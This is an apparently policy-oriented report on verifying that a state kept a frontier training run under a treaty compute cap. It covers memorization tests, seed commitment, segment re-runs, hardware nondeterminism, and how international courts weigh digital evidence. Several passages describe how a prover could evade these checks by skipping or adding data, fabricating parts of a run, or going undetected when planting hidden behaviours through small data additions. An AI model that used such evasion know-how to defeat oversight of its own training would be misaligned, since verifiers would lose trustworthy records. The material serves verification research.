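The double bars mean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. The error is the distance between the two end points divided by their average distance from their shared starting point. If both lie 10 units from the start and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 0.02. If the reported checkpoint instead lay 10 units from the start in an unrelated direction, the error would be about 1.4. A segment passes if the error stays below a threshold in nearly all re-runs. Lowering the threshold lets fewer false segments pass but fails more honest ones.

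Re-running a segment takes as much computing as running it originally did, so the verifier can re-run only a few. Choi and colleagues therefore added tests that need less computing and can be applied to every segment, partly to help the verifier decide which ones to re-run.

### What a model remembers

A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training moves on. Choi and colleagues measure it by comparing a passage d with validation text, which the prover keeps out of training:

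M(d, W) = average loss on validation text − loss on d

Suppose at one checkpoint the validation text has an average loss of 3.00 and the passage has a loss of 2.90, so M is 0.10. At the previous checkpoint, M was 0.01. The increase of 0.09 suggests that the model trained on the passage between the two checkpoints.

Such jumps can reveal data that the prover claims to have used but skipped. A skipped passage behaves like validation text, because the model never saw it. The verifier works out the jump for many validation passages and finds the line below which the lowest 10 percent fall. Passages that the model really trained on should seldom fall below that line, and skipped ones should do so about 10 percent of the time. The test statistic is

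λ = share of declared passages below the line / share of validation passages below the line

If 2 percent of the declared passages fall below the line, λ is 0.2, and State B skipped at most about 20 percent of the segment. Some passages that were used in training also fall below the line, so State B may have skipped none. A high λ is therefore a reason to re-run the segment, but it does not establish a breach.

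Even a state accused of training too much could have a motive to skip declared data, because it could train on undeclared data instead and the amount of training in each segment would still look right.

The memorization test needs little compute because computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, and a sample of 1 percent of the passages is enough. The verifier needs losses for a segment's sample at two checkpoints, plus losses for a sample of validation text and a sample of training data in general. Four 1 percent samples at a third of the work come to 1.3 percent of the original training compute, which is the overhead of "as little as 1.3%" that Choi and colleagues report. Re-runs take additional compute. State B's declared run, with half the tokens that State A alleges, took 8.4 × 10^25 operations, so the memorization tests alone would need about 1.1 × 10^24, or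 three and a half times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### Committing to the seed and the data order

To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both have to come from a seed that the prover computes from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the passages in the data set, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number. The prover chooses r, which makes it possible to run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators turn the seed into starting weights and a shuffled order for the passages. Anyone with the hashes can repeat the calculation.

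Changing one letter in one passage changes the seed, which changes every starting weight and the order of all the passages. State B therefore cannot choose starting weights to suit a model it has already finished. It also cannot tailor a passage to a particular moment in the run, because it does not know when the passage will come up until it has fixed the entire data set.

The verifier still has to confirm that the run followed the declared order, and can use the memorization effect for this too. The verifier takes 100 passages from one segment and counts how many show a jump larger than the median for the training data in general. If the declared order is invented, about 50 should, and a count of 70 or more would occur by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

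Choi and colleagues do not prove uniqueness. They give reasons to think that finding a second valid history for a large network would take an impossible amount of searching, but the same claim is false for the simplest models. Uniqueness also requires the developer to adopt the seed rule before the run begins. Re-running may still work on an old run that nobody planned to verify, but it would then test only faithfulness.

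### The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run. They also studied three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia, publishes the exact order of the models' training data.

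In the GPT-2 run, the average memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, as the method requires. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Near the end of training, the effect became hard to see in the 70-million-parameter model but stayed clear in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging for State B's model, which is 400 times larger still, though the trend may not continue at that size.

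To test whether skipped data could be detected, researchers left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. Using a 1 percent sample, the λ test consistently distinguished honest segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5 percent of the data was missing.

Undeclared data, which matters more in State B's case, was harder to find. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more data as computer code to one segment. The memorization test detected neither, since a verifier cannot test for passages it does not know about. But the distance between the checkpoints on either side of the segment was suspiciously large, and re-running the segment produced a clearly different result from the reported one.

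The paper acknowledges that its method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or the small additions of data that plant a hidden behavior in a model. It would also miss very small direct edits to the weights. Cheaters might evade the tests by combining methods that the tests catch separately, or by misreporting the training settings. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the segments and access to the prover's data, code and weights, which raises the problem of how to re-run the training without disclosing them.

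The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training, and the prover cannot commit to data that do not exist yet. This gap was fairly small in 2023 but has grown now that developers get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning.

### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction p of the segments are false, and the verifier chooses n segments at random after State B has fixed its records, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5 percent of the segments are false, 60 re-runs will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 1 segment in 1,000 is false, that probability falls to about 6 percent.

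These odds are good for testing State A's allegation. If State B hid 35 trillion tokens among the 35 trillion it declared, spread evenly over the run, every segment would be false, and re-running one should expose it. If State B instead did the extra training after the last declared checkpoint, every segment would pass, but that checkpoint would not match the model State B uses. The tribunal therefore needs the weights of the model in use, or a reliable hash of them, as well as the training history.

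Re-running parts of a training history is less likely to catch a small fraud. If one segment is false but training continues honestly from the altered weights, every later segment passes.

The cost of 60 re-runs depends on how finely State B's checkpoints divide the run.

| Segments in State B's run | Storage for full checkpoints | 60 re-runs, as a share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 560 terabytes | 60 percent |
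| 1,000 | 5.6 petabytes | 6 percent |
| 10,000 | 56 petabytes | 0.6 percent |

If the declared run took 120 days, each of its 10,000 segments would take about 17 minutes on State B's own cluster. All 60 re-runs would take about 17 hours there, or two weeks on a cluster of 1,000 similar chips.

State B cannot save space by keeping only the weights, because an exact restart also needs the optimizer's state, the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator (Xia, Xu and Wang 2026, *ReplayAudit*). Nguyen and colleagues offer a better method. The developer seals its checkpoints a batch at a time, learns which segments the verifier has drawn from that batch, keeps those and deletes the rest. In their tests this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier announces a fixed total of 60 draws as the run goes along, State B knows after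 the sixtieth that nobody will check the remainder. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the chance of a check never drops to zero.

### SciCheck's measurements

Nguyen and colleagues compared the sampling formula with real training runs. In their system, SciCheck, a scientist posts a full specification of a run to a public ledger before training and commits to checkpoints along the way. A second scientist trains a reference model to the same specification and compares statistics from every step of the submitted run with those of the reference run. The second scientist also re-runs ten random segments of 50 steps each.

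One experiment included 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small network, none with more than about 500,000 parameters. Some simulated scientists were honest, while others tampered with the weight updates, corrupted part of the data, or made up part of the run.

In the main experiment, SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two kinds of network and 4.4 percent for the third. It caught every run with tampered updates or corrupted data. It accepted 31 to 47 percent of the runs in which a tenth of the training was fabricated, 2 to 4 percent of those with three tenths fabricated, and none of those with half fabricated. By the formula, ten re-runs should miss a run that is one-tenth fabricated 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), which fits the measurements reasonably well. Twenty-nine re-runs would raise the chance of catching such a run to 95 percent.

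Statistical detectors did much worse on their own. None separated made-up runs from honest ones much better than chance, because the made-up figures imitated genuine training. A smooth, plausible training log is therefore weak evidence unless someone re-runs part of the training.

The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. For State B's model, the reference run alone would take another 8.4 × 10^25 operations. Few states would pay for that, and it seems at odds with a treaty meant to restrain such runs. The re-runs themselves took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and are the part worth borrowing, although Nguyen and colleagues did not test them against forgers who adapt to the checks.

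Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random choice by using the trainer's own log to send more of the re-runs to unusual-looking steps. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a short extra round of training. When the trainer had used a false learning rate, the method took 49 or 67 percent less time, depending on the setting, than purely random choice to reach the same chance of selecting a false step. When the trainer had skipped updates, which left little trace in the log, it took 38 percent more time. The researchers set the sample sizes knowing where the false steps were, which a real verifier would not know. Since State B writes its own log, State A would be wise to keep a large share of its choices purely random.

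### Why two chips give different answers

A tolerance is needed because chips don't all do the same arithmetic. They store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get different results. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

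An AI chip splits each large sum among thousands of processing threads. Different chip models split it differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can change the order in which the pieces arrive. A re-run may at first differ from the original only in the last binary digit of one number, but the difference grows because each training step uses the result of the one before.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software and seed and with the settings meant to make results repeatable. Repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical results, but the results differed between types. An image classifier's accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 percent. A fine-tuned GPT-2 ended with a perplexity of 4.18 on two types and 4.22 on the third, a difference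 of about 0.01 in the loss.

Their remedy is to do the calculations with more digits than the final model needs and round after each layer of the network. Most discrepancies are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. But occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice in the close cases. With this method, all three types of chip produced identical weights.

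Identical weights have identical hashes, so the two sides no longer have to argue about tolerances. If the auditor's final hash differs from the trainer's, they compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a history with 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 comparisons find the first segment on which they differ. A judge's own expert then needs to re-run only that segment to see who is right.

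With this method, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long because the auditor repeats the entire run. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 20 megabytes per step, and an audit needed only a couple of dozen of the millions of entries in it. The largest model tested had 117 million parameters, and Srivastava and colleagues have not adapted the method to training spread over many chips, which is how developers train every large model. Frontier developers also do much of their arithmetic with 16 or fewer bits per number to gain speed, and using extra digits would slow them down.

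The trainer could also cheat by choosing its close roundings to favor one outcome over another. Srivastava and colleagues think it would have very little ability to manipulate the result this way, since it would still have to train on the agreed data with the agreed settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

### Living with the differences

The alternative is to accept small discrepancies and measure how large they get in honest runs. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuning on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD. It compares gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to update each weight. It sets limits from an early stretch of honest training, and a segment fails if its gradients differ by more than those limits.

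The limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. Even this low rate matters, because a tribunal would probably order many re-runs. If each of 60 re-runs has an independent 0.433 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm against an honest state is about 23 percent. Su and colleagues use looser limits for actual audits, which cut the error to 0.1 percent or less in most of their tests, though it rose to 1.1 percent in one case where the limits were set on a different kind of data. A treaty should therefore not let one failed segment decide a case. Choi and colleagues recommend re-running a failed segment several times to see whether the reported checkpoint is a clear outlier among the results.

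Su and colleagues estimate that having a five-member committee re-run 5 percent of the steps adds 14.3 percent to the computation. The estimate is for a modeled run of a million steps that adjusts 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. They warn that the limits may not hold after large changes to the model, the software or the hardware.

### The distance to a frontier run

All the published tests of re-running by a suspicious outsider are small compared with the run in State B's case.

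| Test | Largest model | What the researchers re-ran |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 23 million parameters | Image-classifier training, from single steps to a whole run |
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million (memorization tests up to 1 billion) | Segments of 1,000 steps |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Whole runs on three types of chip |
| Su and colleagues | 4 billion, most of them fixed | Fine-tuning, in stretches of up to 4,000 steps |
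| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion, nearly all of them fixed | 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, matched bit for bit |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 million | Segments of 50 steps |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, roughly one 15-millionth of the treaty's cap. Xia and colleagues came closest in model size, but they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

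Developers already re-run training steps at full scale to help find faulty chips. A chip can make an arithmetic error without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google expected such errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, and a fully deterministic system helped it trace them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training a later model on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. Software immediately repeated any step with suspicious readings. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those involved real hardware errors.

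According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote training software that gives the same result to the last bit, with little loss of speed, by fixing the order in which the chips add numbers. Choi and colleagues had written in 2023 that hardware noise made identical runs impossible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which argues that open AI models should be reproducible, now calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem and reports that one team has made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. That would let a verifier re-run this stage of training, although a developer still could not commit to the data in advance. The loss of speed has been larger when models are answering users. Early versions of such software cut the rate of output by about 62 percent, and later work reduced the loss to about 34 percent.

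These systems make large-scale re-running look feasible, but in each case the developer was checking its own work, normally with its own machines and staff. State A's experts would need State B's software and either the same chips or supervised time on State B's cluster. If State B designs its own chips, State A may be unable to buy them. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could re-run a disputed segment itself, saving checkpoints closer together, and that the verifier could have it repeat this until the pieces were small enough for the verifier to check on its own equipment.

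Silent errors would also give State B a defense that the tribunal could not dismiss. On Gemini 2.5's figures, about 150 steps in a million involved real hardware faults, which Google caught. If State B's developer was less careful and left such faults in a run of 10,000 segments of 100 steps each, up to 1.5 percent of the honestly recorded segments would fail an exact comparison. At that rate, sixty random re-runs would include at least one of these segments about 60 percent of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), which covers jobs on around 10,000 chips, reports that such errors become more frequent as runs grow and that replay tests to find them add significant overhead. Experts may be able to tell a stray hardware error from trillions of missing tokens by the size of the discrepancy and the number of segments that fail. A tribunal would want the two states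 to agree on how to draw that distinction before the first re-run.

Re-running the training gets harder as years pass. A case about a 2027 run could easily come to a hearing in 2037, and State B may have scrapped the chips by then. A rounding log might make it possible to use newer chips instead, but only if State B recorded one in 2027.

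## Leaving judges free to weigh the records

By the time of the hearing, State A's only evidence may be an unsealed log from chips that no longer exist. An international court would almost certainly still consider it, because international courts have few rules that exclude evidence. When one side questions a document's authenticity, the judges usually keep it in the file and give it less weight.

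International courts are less strict about admitting evidence than courts with juries, where a judge may keep an unreliable document from the jurors. In international courts, professional judges decide the facts, and they have to explain in writing why they believed one record and not another. They also have no police to send for a better copy, so a court that turned away imperfect evidence would often have little left.

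Strict rules can also help the guilty. Suppose a treaty let a tribunal consider only logs that the developer sealed during the run. State B could carry out a forbidden run without sealing anything, and the tribunal could not then consider its incriminating log, even if an engineer smuggled out a copy on a disk. Judges who are free to weigh the log can take into account who is relying on it. The missing seal is a serious weakness if State B offers the log to show that it stayed under the cap. If State A offers an unsealed log that shows 70 trillion tokens, the judges mainly need to know whether it came from State B's servers, because State B had no reason to forge evidence against itself.

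Free weighing also adapts better to technical change. A treaty drafted in 2025 might have named a signature scheme that engineers are already replacing. Judges with discretion can take a new weakness into account as soon as an expert explains it, without waiting for states to amend the treaty.

### Why some records count for more

One way to put a number on probative value is to compare how likely a record would be under each side's story:

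weight = P(record | State B complied) / P(record | State B cheated)

Suppose State B's log shows 35 trillion tokens. State B would very likely have such a log if it had complied, say with a probability of 0.95, and would probably have forged one if it had cheated, say with a probability of 0.8. The log's weight is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, so it hardly helps State B.

Suppose experts re-run a random sample of segments, and a forged history would pass this check only 5 percent of the time. The chance of seeing a log that passes is still about 0.95 if State B complied, but it is 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04, if State B cheated. The weight, which is the ratio of these two chances, rises to about 24.

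An engineer's message complaining that the run has gone over the cap may be the strongest evidence. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a message exists when State B cheated, and a 0.1 percent chance when it complied, the message is 100 times more likely under State A's account.

These probabilities are invented, and international courts do not make such calculations. But the practice of the International Court of Justice is fairly close to this reasoning.

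### How the International Court of Justice sorts evidence

The Court's Statute contains almost nothing on admissibility. Its main restriction is that the Court may refuse a new document submitted after the filing deadline unless the other side agrees to it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court said it was free, within its Statute and Rules, to estimate the value of each piece of evidence.

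This freedom extends to evidence that a state obtained unlawfully. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. The British navy then swept the channel without Albania's consent and recovered mines. In its 1949 judgment, the Court held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still used what the navy had found. State A could cite that precedent if its spies had copied a log from State B's servers. The Court has seldom had to rule on forged documents, partly because in *Qatar v. Bahrain* Qatar stopped relying on the ones it had submitted.

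In *DRC v. Uganda* (2005), in which the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Uganda of invading its territory, the Court explained how it weighed a mass of UN reports, press articles and military documents. It was cautious about material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge, and paid particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representatives acknowledged facts unfavorable to that state. It also valued testimony from people whom experienced judges had already questioned, such as the witnesses before a Ugandan commission of inquiry.

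Training records do well on some of these points and badly on others. Training software writes the log during the run, so nobody prepares it for the case. A summary that State B's lawyers wrote ten years later would deserve much more caution. An expert report commissioned by State A would too, although the other side can check any re-run the expert did by repeating it.

But nearly all of State B's records come from a single source. Its log, checkpoints and job schedule may agree because one team wrote them all. The judges also need to know when a record was made before they can prefer it as evidence from the time. A timestamp from 2027 would settle that. Without one, they would be relying on a date that State B could have typed in later.

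### How sure the judges must be

The state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it, so State A would have to show that the run exceeded the cap. How sure the judges must be depends on how serious the accusation is. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and punish those responsible, it required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

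The higher standard is very hard to meet. Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Bosnia met it only for the massacre at Srebrenica, and that neither side met it in a later case between Croatia and Serbia. Without convincing proof of a general plan, the Court infers genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable.

The standard that would apply to a training cap is unclear. Accusing a state of exceeding a limit by 70 percent would be grave if states had adopted the cap to prevent a catastrophe, though not comparable to accusing it of genocide. The Court has also been demanding in cases unrelated to genocide. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States had to show that Iran laid the mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Divers had found other mines in the area with serial numbers matching those of mines that American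 forces had found aboard an Iranian ship. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that the Court had never explained what standard it was applying.

That should worry State A, because a power reading that fits its allegation, or a defector's account of a second site, is the same kind of evidence as a matching serial number. The states could avoid the uncertainty by writing a standard of proof into the treaty. Judges would still be free to weigh each record, but both sides would know how much proof is enough.

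### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Court most recently dealt with evidence in a case that The Gambia brought in 2019, accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled against Myanmar by nine votes to six. Trapp (2026) writes in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that this was the first time it had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

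The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a 54-paragraph chapter on questions of proof. Forty-nine of those paragraphs deal with the weight of different kinds of evidence, one with the burden of proof and one with the standard of proof. The chapter has no heading for admissibility.

Before the judgment, an analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site, explained how the ordinary rule on the burden of proof works in practice. Myanmar had no legal duty to disprove the findings of the UN's Fact-Finding Mission, which had investigated the violence. If Myanmar said nothing, the Court would still examine the mission's reports for itself, but the judges would be more likely to find them reliable and The Gambia's case proved. State B would face the same choice about whether to answer a critical report from treaty inspectors.

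International lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court again required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and tied the level of certainty to the seriousness of the allegation. He thinks the same standard would apply to war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that in practice nobody can distinguish it from the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

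Most of the argument over evidence concerned the work of non-judicial investigators. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that the Fact-Finding Mission's reports and the statements it had collected fell short of what the Court should consider (CNI News, *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards*, 2026). He also warned against simply assuming that a campaign group's report proved the fact a party cited it for, Courthouse News reported. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) described Myanmar's position as a warning against outsourcing judgment to non-judicial bodies.

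The Court was willing to use the reports but did not give them all the same weight. The Fact-Finding Mission had asked only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe something, which is a fairly low standard. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, the judges considered this a reason for some caution, but they found the mission's methods rigorous and its work more credible overall than similar sources in earlier cases. They gave considerable weight to the reports of a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence with a criminal court's standard in mind.

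If an AI treaty created an inspection body, its findings would probably carry more weight in court when the inspectors had worked to a high standard of proof and described their methods in detail. A report that found "reasonable grounds" to suspect a breach might be enough to start a case, but State A would need more to win it.

The Gambia also relied on satellite images alongside UN reports, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The Court found that about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed, according to the online guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The Fact-Finding Mission had given the same figure in 2018, based on satellite images. The judges therefore seem to have relied on the investigators' interpretation of the images, so they did not have to analyse the images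 themselves.

The judgment also has eight paragraphs on a network of Facebook pages linked to Myanmar's military. In 2024 the Investigative Mechanism published an analysis of such a network. The pages appeared to be unrelated, and some were about celebrities. The investigators connected them through shared administrators and through internet addresses that the military also used. An expert would make a similar inference from cluster records, where the same account names or machine addresses might link two supposedly separate jobs.

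The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable alternative to genocidal intent. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that the judges agreed on the test but disagreed on which inferences the evidence allowed. Such splits can occur under free assessment of evidence because two careful judges may draw different conclusions from the same file.

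A dispute over a training cap might be less exposed to this problem, since the treaty could make it a breach to exceed the cap for any reason. The judges would then have to decide how much computation took place, not what State B intended. They would still need a method, as Klamberg asks of courts, for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation rules out the accusation. For example, if State B attributed a data center's power use to ordinary users' questions, its experts would have to show that there were enough questions to explain it, and even then some of the chips could have been used for training.

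### Experts chosen by the court

Under Article 50 of its Statute, the Court can ask any person or organization to carry out an inquiry or give an expert opinion. The parties can comment on the report, and the judges do not have to accept it.

The best example is still the Corfu Channel case, in which the Court had to decide whether somebody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. It appointed three naval officers as experts, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and later sent them to the coast. They stood at the lookout points at night to test whether they could see and hear a passing vessel. They concluded that a normal lookout would have noticed the minelaying, and the Court gave their opinion great weight. A court could similarly ask experts to re-run a segment of training.

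The Court also weighs its own experts' evidence freely. After the 2005 judgment against Uganda, Congo claimed more than $11 billion in compensation, and the Court appointed four experts on subjects such as the death toll and the value of looted minerals. When it awarded $325 million in 2022, it drew on their estimates for natural resources but did not accept the death toll that one of them had derived from population surveys.

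In State B's case, a court-appointed expert could pick segments at random, supervise the re-runs and report the results without showing State A's engineers the weights. Each government could send its own experts to observe and object. But the Court has appointed experts in only a few cases since 1946, and none of them had to examine anything as technical as a large training run.

### The International Criminal Court

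The International Criminal Court also leaves most questions about evidence to its judges. Article 69(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets them rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence, taking into account its probative value and any harm it might do to a fair trial or to the fair evaluation of a witness's testimony. Rule 63(2) of the Court's rules of procedure authorizes them to "assess freely all evidence submitted".

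A narrower provision, Article 69(7), excludes some evidence that investigators obtained by violating the Statute or human rights. Otherwise, judges can rule on each item when a party submits it, or wait until the judgment to assess its relevance and weight. The Court's Appeals Chamber accepted the second method in 2018. The rules also forbid judges to impose a legal requirement of corroboration, so a single record could in theory prove a fact if it left no reasonable doubt.

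The case of Ahmad Al Mahdi is the usual example of digital evidence at this court. Al Mahdi helped lead a 2012 attack on mausoleums and a mosque in Timbuktu, Mali. Prosecutors had satellite images from before and after the destruction, and photographs and videos from the internet. Analysts matched features in the videos to places on the ground, and the prosecution showed the judges an interactive presentation combining the images with a map of each site.

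But Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, and the trial took three days in August 2016. The judges still had to satisfy themselves that the facts supported the admission, and they heard three prosecution witnesses. No defense expert disputed the date of an image or argued that somebody had edited a video. The case shows that judges can follow this type of evidence when experts present it clearly, but it offers little guidance on what they would do if the accused claimed a file was fake.

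### The Duterte dispute

In September 2026, lawyers argued more directly about authentication in the case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. He faces charges of crimes against humanity over his campaign against illegal drugs. The prosecution had gathered a large volume of material, much of it from public websites and social media.

On 3 September, Duterte's lead counsel, Peter Haynes, asked the judges to amend the E-Court Protocol, which governs how the parties submit electronic evidence and which details they record for each file. He wanted a new field for "expert verification" of open-source evidence, which comes from public sources, and user-generated evidence, which ordinary people record or post. Millenas (2026) reported in *Duterte camp asks ICC to tighten verification of digital evidence*, for the Philippine fact-checking outlet VERA Files, that the field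 would indicate whether an expert report accompanied an item.

The defense argued that a web address is not enough because it shows where investigators found a video, but not how they discovered it, whether anyone had edited or independently checked it, or whether investigators had used AI tools to filter the evidence. The defense also worried about OTPLink, the prosecution's online system for receiving evidence from the public, because it has no identity check. People could use it to submit forgeries that were also circulating online, a danger the prosecution had recognized.

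The proposed expert report would identify the source of an item, establish its chain of custody, state whether it was an original or a copy, and give its technical data. It would also describe the expert's qualifications and methods, including the steps taken to verify the item and look for signs of editing. Much of this resembles the advice in the Berkeley Protocol, a UN-backed guide to investigations that use online sources. The defense said that without such information the judges would find it very difficult to assess relevance and admissibility under Article 69(4).

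The acting prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, opposed the request in a filing on 9 September. Niang accepted that some items, such as an anonymous video on social media, might need an expert. But he argued that a blanket requirement would be unreasonable and inefficient, and that the court had admitted similar evidence before without expert reports. He said material from the United Nations, government websites, groups such as Human Rights Watch and reputable news organizations should not need an expert report, according to *ICC prosecution opposes Duterte defense bid to require expert reports* (Millenas, 2026). In his view, the party submitting an item should decide whether it needed expert support.

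The judges refused the defense request on 28 September. They said the proposal went well beyond adding a field, because it would in effect require expert reports for all digital evidence. Given the volume of material, many of the reports could prove unnecessary, and producing them could delay the trial, which was due to start on 30 November.

The proposal would also have reversed the order the judges had already set for the case. Under their directions, the defense first identifies a problem with a particular item, and the prosecution then decides whether it needs supporting material, such as an expert report. The judges did grant a prosecution request to add a field for web addresses, to show where each item was online when investigators captured it. *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence* (Millenas, 2026) reported that they gave the court's registry until 2 October to file the amended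 protocol.

This seems sensible for thousands of videos, most of which the defense will probably never dispute. It lets experts concentrate on the few that matter. Training records would need the same approach, because a million-line log, thousands of checkpoints and months of chip readings are far too much to authenticate item by item.

This approach carries over only partly. The defense can watch a video and notice that the shadows are wrong, but State A can identify a problem with State B's log only if it receives enough detail, and a competent forger will leave no obvious mistakes. Niang's exception for government websites would also be dangerous here, because the accused government supplies the records. A tribunal in an AI case could keep the Duterte judges' sequence, but it should give State A's experts some access first.

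### Telephone records in the Ayyash case

The closest parallel to cluster records comes from the Special Tribunal for Lebanon. In February 2005 a truck bomb in Beirut killed Lebanon's former prime minister, Rafik Hariri, and 21 other people. The tribunal tried Salim Ayyash and three other men in their absence. No witness placed them at the scene, and the case rested mainly on mobile phone records.

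The phone company's equipment automatically created a call data record for every call. The record listed the two numbers, the time and length of the call, the identity of the handset and the antenna that carried the signal, but not what anyone said. Similarly, a cluster's job schedule shows who used which machines, but not what the model was learning.

UN investigators, and later the tribunal's prosecutors, obtained records covering essentially all of the country's mobile traffic over several years. This was too much to present in court, so analysts searched the databases for particular numbers and produced call sequence tables, which listed each phone's activity in chronological order.

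The tables showed eight phones that called only one another, which prosecutors named the Red network. Its users followed Hariri's movements for weeks, made their last calls about two minutes before the explosion, and never used the phones again. To link one of the phones to Ayyash, analysts showed that it had repeatedly traveled with other phones that appeared to be his, connecting to the same or neighboring antennas at about the same times.

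Defense lawyers challenged almost every stage of this work. They argued that the companies had handed over private data without a judge's order. They objected that the tables were not ordinary business records because the prosecution had made them for the trial. They also disputed how precisely an antenna could locate a phone, since a phone does not always connect to the nearest antenna, and questioned who had been carrying the phone.

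The judges wanted to hear how the phone companies had created, stored and retrieved the original records, and how analysts had turned them into tables. Company employees explained their systems, and the defense could question them. Other experts testified about the coverage of each antenna and the patterns in the calls. In 2015 the Trial Chamber held that the transfer of the data had been lawful, and the Appeals Chamber agreed.

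Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement to which prosecutors linked the accused, also said outside the courtroom that Israel could have manipulated the phone data. In 2010 Lebanon had arrested an employee of Alfa, one of its two mobile companies, on suspicion of spying for Israel. The judges still relied on the records.

In August 2020 the Trial Chamber convicted Ayyash and acquitted the other three. It accepted that the phone networks existed, but it was not convinced of everything the prosecution inferred from them. For instance, it was not sure that Hassan Merhi had used a phone central to the charge. In 2022 the Appeals Chamber took a different view of the evidence and convicted Merhi and one of the other two acquitted men.

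The case shows that judges can convict on enormous machine-made records that they could not have analyzed themselves. It also suggests that the witnesses on a training cluster should be the people who ran its scheduler and the analysts who searched the scheduler's database. But three facts made the judges' task easier than it would be in State B's case.

The phone companies were not on trial, and they created their records for billing and network management before anyone knew that investigators would want them. The investigators received almost all of these records, so they could search for phones that nobody had told them about. If State B hands over only the job schedules for its declared cluster, State A's analysts cannot search its other records for an undeclared run. State B's engineers may also be too frightened to answer questions honestly if their families live in State B.

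### Can judges understand the evidence?

The main objection to free weighing is that judges cannot assess such records without help. Most have spent their careers in law, diplomacy or universities. They may not know whether a reproduction error of 0.02 is suspicious, or why a genuine log can contain the same step number twice. They might also give too much weight to a long log with a smooth loss curve.

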